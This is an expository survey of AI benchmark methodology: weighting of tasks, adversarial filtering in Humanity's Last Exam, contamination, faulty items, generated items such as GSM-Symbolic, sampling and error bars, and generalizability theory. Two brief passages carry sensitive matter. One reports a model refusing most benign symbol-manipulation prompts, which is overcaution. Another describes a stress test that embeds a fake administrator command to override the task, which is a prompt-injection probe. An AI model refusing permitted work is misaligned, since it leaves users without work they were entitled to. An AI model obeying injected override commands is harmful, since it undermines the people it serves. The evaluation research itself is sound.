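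Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration to "methodological convenience", because programming tasks are easy to specify and their results easy to check. This agrees with what Bean and colleagues found about exact matching, but Wang and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of items without asking the designers. They also mention another possible reason, which is that software can speed up work in many other fields. If so, programming might deserve more weight than it would get based on the number of programmers alone.

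Employment is only one possible way to weight tasks, and total pay is another. If one occupation has a million workers earning $40,000 and another has 200,000 earning $200,000, the first gets five times the weight by employment and the same weight by total pay. The study compares benchmarks with both distributions. Both include physical work that a software agent cannot do. Neither would suit someone worried about misuse, who would put most of the weight on a few dangerous tasks that hardly anyone does for a living. The 7.6% shows that a typical agent benchmark is a poor guide to the average American job, but not that its designers chose badly, since they may have wanted to measure something else.

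To build *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This produced 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 items for each occupation, based on their own work, and other experts reviewed them. The public part of the benchmark has five items per occupation, or 220 in all.

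This M is much better justified than most, but its weights are still largely a matter of convenience. Pay determined which occupations were included but not how much each one counts, so in a plain average each occupation counts for 1/44 however many people work in it. In the public set, an item worth an estimated $12.59 counts as much as one worth $4,114.20. The models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025 did best on work that takes a person less than two hours and steadily worse on longer work, so weighting the items by hours would probably have lowered their scores.

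GDPval also leaves out the parts of each occupation that require conversations with other people, personal data or proprietary software, and each prompt gives the full context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, so that the model had to work out more for itself, GPT-5 did worse. Even so, the 220 public items reach 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills in Wang and Vijayvargiya's mapping, and no other benchmark in that study reaches more of either. WorkArena has over 70 times as many items but reaches six families and nine skills.

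Choosing items by the skills that occupations share requires fewer items. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used 16 items in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these represent 287 occupations that use computers, and 71.9% of the daily tasks in them. The estimate depends on the assumption that, for example, writing in one occupation is much like writing in another.

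### Keeping the questions that models fail

Phan and colleagues built HLE to separate leading models, which were scoring above 90% on popular sets such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They had contributors try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question could go forward only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, who refined them and selected the final set.

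The first scores were very low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and, on the text-only questions, 13.4% for o3-mini. The filter would have produced low scores even if the models had known a great deal. For example, a model might get 60% of the submitted questions right every time, 30% wrong every time, and the other 10% right half the time. It would average 65%. The filter would remove all of the first group and about half of the last, and the model would score about 7% on a second try at the remaining questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small differences near zero.

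The filter can also distort comparisons between models. It removes the questions that the filtering models can answer but keeps many that an equally good model with different gaps in its knowledge would get right, so that model will score higher than the filtering models.

Scores are now much higher. In February 2026, *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard. Newer models can answer many of the questions that the models of early 2025 couldn't answer. Different gaps in knowledge can't explain much of the rise, because the additional models that Phan and colleagues tested after the filtering all scored 13.4% or lower.

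The filter determined where the scale started, so the rise from 8.0% to 38% does not mean that models know nearly five times as much. If the imaginary model improved until it could answer everything, its score would rise from 7% to 100% on the filtered set, but only from 65% to 100% on the submitted questions. Phan and colleagues wrote in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself show an ability to do research.

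### Specialising in a known set

Once a set is public, its items can end up in training data. Developers can also practise on similar questions, or try many versions of a system and keep the one with the best score, which they can do in good faith. If a team builds 20 versions that would all average 70% over the wider task space, and their results vary independently, the best will score about 79% on a fixed set of 100 items by luck alone. On 2,500 items it will score about 72%. Bean and colleagues compare this to overfitting, since a field that keeps trying to improve on one set will gradually select methods that suit it.

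*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the loss with a simple formula. It treats an item's usefulness for comparing leading models as a number that is highest when the item's difficulty matches those models' level, multiplied by (1 − z), where z measures how predictable the item has become on a scale from 0 to 1. At z = 0.5, an item has lost half its usefulness. The formula is an assumption, and the paper does not estimate z for any real item. It is still useful because it covers more than leaked answers, since developers who have never seen a particular question can still optimise for the set's format, scoring rule and mix of topics.

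Private items reveal only some kinds of specialisation. HLE's organisers keep a hidden set, and a model that does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones has probably specialised in the public ones. Researchers have also written new questions in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and models did significantly worse on these than on the originals. But if designers choose hidden items in the same way as public ones, both sets have the same distribution. A model that has specialised in short, exactly marked academic questions will do well on both, so comparing its scores won't reveal that specialisation.

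### Removing faulty items

Selecting questions that models get wrong also raises the share of faulty questions. If 2% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and models can answer 80% of the sound ones, the filter removes that 80%. It keeps nearly all the faulty questions, because correct answers to them count as mistakes. Faulty questions then make up about 9% of the remainder, and the human reviewers have to find them.

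Faults are common in other benchmarks too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults, serious enough to make an item unsolvable, in 25.7% of the items. In one type of fault, the instructions require a program that is not installed. In another, the marking software rejects a correct answer because it lacks a final line break. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where answers are usually numbers, and 42.2% in safety, where marking is more complicated.

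When people checked 56 of the major faults the auditing agent reported, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the major faults it reported, the share of items with major faults would be about 19% rather than 25.7%. But the agent also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had identified independently.

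Removing the flagged items raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also changed the ranking of models. Much of the increase is a correction, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing an impossible item. If 20 of 100 items are unsolvable and a model solves 60 of the other 80, it scores 60% on the full set and 75% on the solvable items.

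Deleting items also changes the weights of those that remain. Across the whole audit, removing every item with a major fault would raise the share of mathematics from 8.9% to 10.4% and cut that of safety from 11.4% to 8.9%. If faults are more common in complicated items, as the differences between fields suggest, deletion will also tilt a single benchmark towards simple ones. Repairing an item keeps it in the set, so the weights do not change. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers proposed repairs to 22 tasks, whereas OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified for its own evaluations.

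The set of questions called HLE has changed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes it as having 3,000 questions, 500 more than it has now. If one model was scored on the larger version and another on the current one, their scores are averages over different sets, so a small gap between them does not show which model would do better on either version.

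## Items produced by a generator

A generator is a program that makes random choices and turns them into items. It can supply new items for every evaluation, whereas the items in a fixed set become familiar once they are public. In *RLVE* (2025), a collection of generators for training language models, each generator consists of a text template with gaps, a program that picks values for the gaps, and a verifier that checks answers. In the sorting task, the program picks a list of numbers, and a difficulty setting controls its length.

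M contains every item that the generator's random choices can produce, and an item's weight in p is the probability of producing it. As Hernández-Orallo points out, a problem generator therefore defines both M and p. The code determines the weights even if the programmer never thought about them.

### A template worked by hand

In the template "Mia packs n apples into bags of k. How many bags does she fill?", n might be any whole number from 13 to 24 and k might be 2, 3, 4 or 6, provided k divides n exactly. Of the 48 pairs of values, 15 meet this condition. A simple program picks n and k at random and tries again whenever the pair fails, which makes all 15 pairs equally likely. Another program might pick k first and then choose n from its multiples.

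| Bag size k | Possible values of n | Weight if the program discards failed pairs | Weight if the program picks k first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 15, 18, 21, 24 | 27% | 25% |
| 4 | 16, 20, 24 | 20% | 25% |
| 6 | 18, 24 | 13% | 25% |

A model that can divide by 2 and 3 but not by 4 or 6 would average 67% on items from the discarding program and 50% on items from the other, even though both programs use the same template, ranges and condition. Answer frequencies also differ. "Four bags" is the correct answer to 13% of items from the discarding program and 21% of items from the other.

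Replacing Mia with a list of 1,000 names would increase M from 15 items to 15,000 without adding any new calculations. Letting n run up to 240 would increase the number of valid pairs from 15 to 285, and the discarding program would then draw about 95% of its items from outside the old range.

### Grammars, game levels and language models

A grammar builds items from rules that can contain one another. For example, an arithmetic expression can be either a number or two smaller expressions joined by an operator. If the program chooses the operator a third of the time, expressions contain one operator on average, but two thirds of them are just a number. If it chooses the operator 45% of the time, the average rises to 4.5 because a few expressions are very large, but 55% still have no operator. Hernández-Orallo likes grammars because p follows directly from the probabilities of the rules, but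 warns that it is hard to exclude unusable or "Frankenstein" problems. The C-test, which generates letter series from small programs, has the same advantage, but it also needed its own rule to exclude ambiguous series.

Other generators build whole environments. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. Random choices determine each level's layout, its graphics, and where and when objects appear. Each game has an easy and a hard setting with different distributions of levels, but levels within each setting still vary a lot in difficulty.

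Language models can write new items, rewrite old ones (as the AI GameStore did with popular games), or write a generator. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model writes code for both the generator and the verifier. The generator can supply any number of items, and the verifier can accept any valid solution instead of a single official answer. When a model writes items directly, nobody can list M. The items' weights depend on the model, the prompt and any later filtering, and evaluators can learn about them only from samples.

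### New draws from the same generator

A good score on generated items most directly supports the claim that a system will do well on further items from the same generator. Even that claim can be wrong if the system has seen too few items. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents to play games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and were then tested on unseen levels. In almost all the games, agents trained on small sets did much better on the levels they had trained on than on unseen ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

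In another experiment, the agents always met the same levels in the same order, as in older game benchmarks. They became competent at the first several levels and rarely got past the twentieth. Testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps in all 16 games for leading methods, with the standard 200 or 500 training levels. These agents learned a single game from scratch, whereas language models have already been trained on a lot of material similar to their test items. Nobody outside the developers knows how much.

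*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models depend on having seen particular items. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, each with a range and any necessary conditions. They drew 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on all 5,000. Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 87% on the originals to 79.1% on the new versions, and o1-preview's fell from 96% to 92.7%. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models reproduce steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

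Part of the paper's case was that scores varied between sets of 100 versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B. But that model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. A system with an independent 79% chance of getting each item right would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the variation is no more than one would expect from any system that makes mistakes. Some of the drops in score on the new versions are also doubtful. The results table lists exactly the same score on them, 25.6%, for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals.

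Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The other twelve models' scores may have dropped too, because a drop of three or four points is hard to detect with just 100 original questions. The generated questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened some number ranges slightly to get enough valid versions, and thought that this made little difference. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models, so some of what had looked like memorisation was probably difficulty with larger numbers.

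Newer models still score slightly lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found an average drop of 2.4 points, with a range of 0.5 to 5.2. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the results of 684 short programs from a public benchmark, then gave each program ten new inputs. GPT-5.2's score fell by 19.5 points from 99.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs. The new inputs can't have been much harder in themselves, so GPT-5.2's score on the public ones was a poor guide to its performance on others.

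The early warning that public items can inflate a model's score therefore still holds, but the size of the effect varies so much between models that it supports few conclusions about language models in general.

### Adding an irrelevant clause

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause with a number that should not affect the answer. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

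The data for this experiment were never released, so Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt them in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that was plausible but did not affect the answer.

| Model | Tested by | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 79.1% | 22.3% |
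| GPT-4o | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qu and Gomes | 85.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qu and Gomes | 95.0% | 78.0% |

Qu and Gomes also tried neutral descriptive clauses. Llama scored 89.8% when the clause contained the same number and 94.1% when it contained no digits. The extra length barely lowered accuracy, the extra number lowered it somewhat, and most of the drop came from clauses that seemed to call for a calculation. Qu and Gomes traced the failures to a group of components in the model that help choose which operations to perform. Amplifying some of these components corrected 51% of the failed items, compared with 19% for components picked at random. The model therefore seems to have a procedure for solving the problems, but a clause that seems to call for a calculation can disrupt it.

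Gemma-2-9B lost 57 points in the original study and 30 in the rebuilt one. The prompts also differed, but the size of the loss evidently depends a lot on who writes the clauses.

The effect persists in smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to mathematics problems in Bangla, and models trained for reasoning lost between 14 and 20 points. The evidence for stronger models is weaker. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 school problems in seven ways, each at up to five levels of severity, and tested four models on 4,473 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the tests with irrelevant and excess context and GPT-4o mini failed them, but the study counts a model as failing only when its score falls below 80% of its own baseline. By that standard, o1-preview's drop in the table above would not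 count as a failure. None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026.

### Outside the tested range

If a generator only produces lists of up to ten numbers, a perfect score doesn't show that a system can sort a hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether models could handle longer items by adding one or two clauses that required further calculation. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 79.1% without extra clauses, 68.1% with one and 41.8% with two, while o1-preview stayed between 92% and 96%. They also trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 items with one extra clause, using templates that they kept out of the test. It improved slightly on items with one extra clause and got worse on items with two.

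Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) collected over 100 generators in *REASONING GYM*, with settings for difficulty, structure and style. Between the easy and hard settings, o3-mini's score dropped by 71.9 points on code tasks, 33.8 on graph tasks and 25.6 on algorithm tasks. Such drops may be a sign that models apply memorised solution patterns, as the researchers suggest, but longer problems also give more opportunities for mistakes. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 82% of ten-step problems and only 36% of fifty-step ones, even if its method is sound.

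Changing the form of the text can also take items outside the tested range. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while some open models lost about half. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead added random typing errors to 100-item samples. There, GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode lost 14.7 points on average, with the largest losses on school mathematics problems. A model can be robust to one distribution of changes but not to another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the changes and how often each occurs.

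Singh and colleagues changed the story but kept the numbers and the calculation. Their language models either wrote a new question from an old solution or moved the old question to a new setting, for example by replacing a plague with a rumour. Scores fell by 4.0 points when they rewrote GSM8K and by 8.3 when they rewrote GSM-Symbolic, compared with 1.2 for plain paraphrases. But these figures partly reflect how the researchers selected the items. They first tested three other models on every rewritten question and discarded many of the questions that all three solved. When they discarded all of them, the strictest setting, the average loss relative to the original score rose to about 28%. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam lowered scores in the same way.

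### From the generator to the real task

People rarely care about generated mazes or problems about bags of apples for their own sake. They hope that success on such items carries over to the work that the generator imitates. Generated items alone cannot show that it does, however many there are, so evaluators also have to test the system on tasks from outside the generator.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators, then tested them on GSM8K and MATH. Both models improved by 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the margin of error. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B only improved from 45.1% to 46.2%. Transfer between generators was uneven too. Training Qwen on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%, while training it on algebra lowered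 its score on visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. Transfer seems to depend on the model and on the pair of tasks. GSM8K and MATH are also exams, so even a large gain on them doesn't show whether the model would be more useful to an engineer.

An endless supply of items doesn't help with this, since they may all be of one kind. The 5,000 items in GSM-Symbolic are variants of 100 school problems, and generating five million would still cover only those 100. Adding generators does widen M. *TRON* (2026) has 520 for visual reasoning alone. But if each generator counts equally in the average, a designer who splits one puzzle into three generators triples its weight. *Reasoning Core* (2025) has fewer, more general generators. Its planning tasks take place in randomly generated domains, so the rules of the problem change as well as the values. But every problem still comes with complete formal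 rules, which real planning problems seldom have.

### What goes wrong with generated items

Some generated items make no sense or have no solution. This problem is small in Procgen, where Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable. Designers can add conditions to exclude faulty items, as in the apple template, but each condition changes the weights of the remaining items. They can also inspect samples, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did by reading ten random items per template. This catches common faults but often misses rarer ones. If one item in twenty is faulty, a sample of ten will contain no faulty items about 60% of the time.

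Valid items can still be too strange to measure what the designer intended. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Counting refusals separately would distinguish them from mathematical errors, but the model's mathematical performance on those items would remain unknown. Golsefid checks how much each item changed instead of relying on the severity requested from the generator. For most kinds of change, the measure is the share of characters that differ, which is easy to reproduce but can miss a single altered word that makes a problem much harder.

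The official answers can also be wrong, because a program that calculates reliably may use a formula that doesn't fit the wording. In one of Singh and colleagues' original problems, Arjun has $1,100, buys four crackers at $0.25 and some pretzels at $1, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In a rewritten version, Priya "spent $1100", bought four baskets at 25 cents and others at 100 cents, and ended up with 1% of her money. The method keeps 1,088 as the answer, but if Priya spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 of the more expensive baskets. Singh and colleagues present this as a harder wording, but a model that reads it literally would be marked wrong. Two people had checked every item in the published sets, so human review can miss such errors.

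Another check is to compare answers from several models. Mirzadeh and colleagues rechecked any item that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This check can miss a wrong answer key when models agree with it. Singh and colleagues found faulty rewritten items on which models still gave the official answer, apparently because they remembered it from the original problem.

Sometimes the right answer is debatable. All four models Golsefid tested did badly when the problem ended with conflicting instructions, such as a supposed administrator's command to override the task. Under the answer key, the model should ignore these instructions, but when they come in the user's own message, obeying them isn't clearly a mistake.

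Versions of one template also tend to succeed or fail together, because they share wording and a method of solution. Treating them as unrelated makes a result look more certain than it is. Długosz and colleagues give each template its own baseline difficulty in their statistical model, and Qu and Gomes resample whole templates to calculate margins of error. Both methods correct for the overstated certainty, but only more templates can make the margins of error much smaller.

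Developers now also use generators to train systems, and *TRON* names Reasoning Gym, *RLVE* and two other collections used for this. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that procedural generation prevents memorisation because no two items are the same. But whether items repeat depends on the size of M, and the apple template would more likely than not repeat one within five draws. Even with a huge M, a system can learn the generator's patterns, such as its range of numbers or the usual order of its clauses, and fresh draws will have the same patterns. Testing on generators not used in training is a better check, but once the code is public, nobody can be sure that a developer hasn't trained on it. Keeping the code secret solves this problem, but outsiders then can't inspect M and p.

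A language model reuses certain names, settings and kinds of trick in the items it writes. Singh and colleagues used several models to write their items, which reduces the influence of any one model. However, language models are trained on much of the same text and may share many of these patterns. Human reviewers can remove bad items, but this doesn't add the kinds of problem that none of the models wrote.

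## Estimating the average from a sample

A generator can supply more items than anyone can afford to run, and even fixed sets can be expensive. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give $9,337 as the cost of running one language model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Evaluators therefore often run only n items and estimate the average over M under p from the results.

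The simplest way is to draw the items independently according to p and take a plain average. The standard error measures how much this average typically varies from one sample to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for results that are either right or wrong:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ n)

For a score of 70% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. If someone repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 items, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

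The formula is unreliable for small samples and extreme scores. It gives a standard error of zero for a system that passes 30 items out of 30, although a system with a true average of 90% would pass all 30 about 4% of the time.

### Stratified, cluster and importance sampling

Evaluators don't have to draw items in proportion to p, as long as they correct for it afterwards. The general method, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, divides each result by its item's chance of selection. If all items have equal weight in p, an item with a 1-in-5 chance of selection stands for five items, and one with a 1-in-50 chance stands for fifty. Every item in M needs some chance of selection, because reweighting can't make up for items that could never appear.

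| Design | How evaluators draw items | How they combine the results | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Independently, according to p | Plain average | Baseline |
| Stratified | Divide M into groups and draw from every group | Average within each group, then weight by the group's share of p | Smaller if results differ between groups |
| Cluster | Draw some of the groups and run the items in them | Plain average if p is equal and every item had the same chance; otherwise divide by the chance | Usually larger for the same n, but often cheaper |
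| Importance | Draw some items more often than p would | Multiply each result by p(item) ÷ the probability of drawing it | Smaller or larger, depending on the choice of items |

Model X from the first section passes 95% of routine items and 20% of hard ones. With 80% of the weight on routine items, its average is 80%, and 100 random items give a standard error of 4.0 points. Stratifying the sample, by drawing exactly 80 routine and 20 hard items, reduces this to 2.6 points because the number of hard items no longer varies by chance. Simple random sampling would need about 230 items to reach the same standard error.

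The best split, Neyman allocation, makes the number of items from each group proportional to the group's weight times the standard deviation of its results. For model X this means 69 routine items and 31 hard ones, which only lowers the error to 2.5 points. An even split gives an error of 2.7 points. Most of the gain in this example comes from grouping the items at all.

These standard deviations are unknown before the test, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated them with a smaller model. They ran it ten times on every question, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and used the agreement among its answers to decide how many questions to draw from each group. With 70 marked answers, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with simple random sampling, which corresponds to a standard error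 about 15% smaller. If the smaller model predicts the standard deviations poorly, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because the draws within each group are random.

Importance sampling is riskier. Liu and colleagues also adapted an existing method that gives each question its own weight, and it did no better than simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The smaller model sometimes had low uncertainty on questions where the larger model had high uncertainty. These questions were rarely drawn, but had huge weights when they were. For example, an item with 1% of the weight in p and a 0.05% chance of selection at each draw gets a weight of 20. In a sample of 100, that one result can move the estimate by 20 percentage points.

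Hernández-Orallo recommends sampling for diversity, since two very similar items provide little more information than one. One of his examples takes ten problems from each of five groups, which contain between 20 and 110 problems. Each result from the largest group then represents 11 problems, and each result from the smallest represents two. He calls this cluster sampling, but by the table's definitions it is stratified sampling, because it draws from every group. Adaptive tests choose each item based on earlier answers, which requires a model of item difficulty.

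Automatic marking can also help, even if it is unreliable. Suppose a program marks 10,000 conversations with a customer-service system and passes 75% of them. People then mark a random 200 of these, and the program's pass rate on those 200 is five points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 70%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Its error depends on how much the program's mistakes vary, so a good program can save a lot of human work.

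All of these methods require evaluators to know each item's chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they got from language models. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be picked as others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimate of average satisfaction stayed biased as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A company that mainly reviews conversations that customers complain about has the same problem.

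### Related items

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the items are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or include several versions of one template, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong. If the groups are of equal size, the variance (the square of the standard error) increases by a factor called the design effect:

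design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × within-group correlation

The correlation is 0 if results in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For 500 items in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 2.0 to about 3.4 points, and the 95% interval becomes 63% to 77%. The estimate is as precise as one from about 179 independent items.

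Miller found effects of this size in real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a within-group correlation of about 0.28. But on RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. Evaluators therefore can't reliably judge the size of the correction from a benchmark's format and have to calculate it from the results.

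### More items or more runs

Repeated runs of one item are also related results. With R runs of each of n independent items:

variance of the average = (variance between items + variance within items ÷ R) ÷ n

More items reduce both parts, while more runs per item reduce only the second. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. With a budget of 500 runs, the standard error is 2.2 points for 500 items run once each, 3.4 points for 100 items run five times each, and 9.3 points for ten items run 50 times each.

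Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes their answers less random, so repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

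Repeating runs can still be the better use of a budget, because a new problem with a reliable answer key often costs much more than another run. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per problem is best when it costs about 88 times as much. Evaluators also need at least two runs to separate the two kinds of variance. *Position* (2025) recommends at least three phrasings of each question, then as many questions as the budget allows, because the number of questions affects the variance most.

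This advice changes if evaluators care only about the items on the list. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed list, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, differences between items are not a source of error, and evaluators can make the interval as narrow as they want by adding runs. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues show that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed list.

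### Comparing two systems on the same items

Suppose system A gets 350 of 500 items right (70%) and system B gets 375 (75%). If the systems took different random samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, and the 95% interval for B's lead would run from −0.5 to 10.5 points. If they took the same items, evaluators can compare their results on each one. Suppose only B is right on 63 items, only A on 38, and both have the same result on the other 399. The standard error is then 2.0 points and the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9, so the lead is statistically significant. The standard error is smaller because the systems' results are correlated, with a correlation of about 0.5 here. The only extra requirement is to keep the results for each item.

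*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, as it is in this example. It also shows that repeated runs are more useful in comparisons than for a single score. This is because the same items tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation between items cancels, and most of what remains is the randomness in each answer, which averaging over runs reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 if evaluators also average over many runs.

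Even so, a small lead often doesn't show which model is better. Zhou and colleagues used paired results to compare neighbouring models on their leaderboard, and could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 pairs.

### Generalizability theory

Judges and prompts also affect scores. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, treats all these sources of variation together. Its universe of admissible observations contains every combination of conditions the evaluator would accept as equally good, such as any item in M with any run and any competent judge. A system's universe score is its average over all these combinations. This extends the average-case score, which covers only items and repeated attempts. Evaluators first run a G-study to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation, then a D-study, which uses those estimates to predict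 the error of other designs, such as one with twice as many judges.

Errors distort a comparison between systems only when they affect some systems more than others. A hard item or a strict judge that lowers every system's score equally leaves the comparison unchanged.

| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| System and item | One system is unusually good at geometry | More items |
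| System and judge | One judge prefers one system's style | More judges |
| System, item and judge | One judge likes one system's answer to a particular question | More items or judges |
| Runs and remaining noise | A judge gives the same answer 3 points, then 4 | More items, judges or runs |

The generalizability coefficient is the variance between the systems' universe scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a conventional target.

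Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates three language models scoring 120 short texts with four versions of the instructions. The texts are what is being measured here, in place of AI systems. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree at 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the coefficient for a single run is 0.74, because another model or prompt would have ranked the texts differently. Five runs of the same model and prompt raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the calculation and are not evidence about real judges.

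Evaluators also have to decide which conditions are fixed. If they only want to know how these three models would mark the texts, disagreement between the models no longer counts as error. In Kishore's largest single-run design, treating the models as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then don't support any claim about how other models would mark the texts.

### Why more items cannot remove disagreement between judges

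Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times per answer. The items came from three well-known sets of open-ended requests. A fourth set, used with a slightly different group of systems, contained items Anand had selected because they separated systems well.

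However many items there are, the coefficient with a single judge cannot exceed this ceiling:

ceiling = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + system-and-judge variance)

The formula does not include the number of items. If one judge consistently prefers a system's style and another consistently dislikes it, adding more questions will not remove their disagreement. When the variance from this disagreement is a quarter of the variance between systems, the ceiling is 0.8.

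| Items | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Current judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
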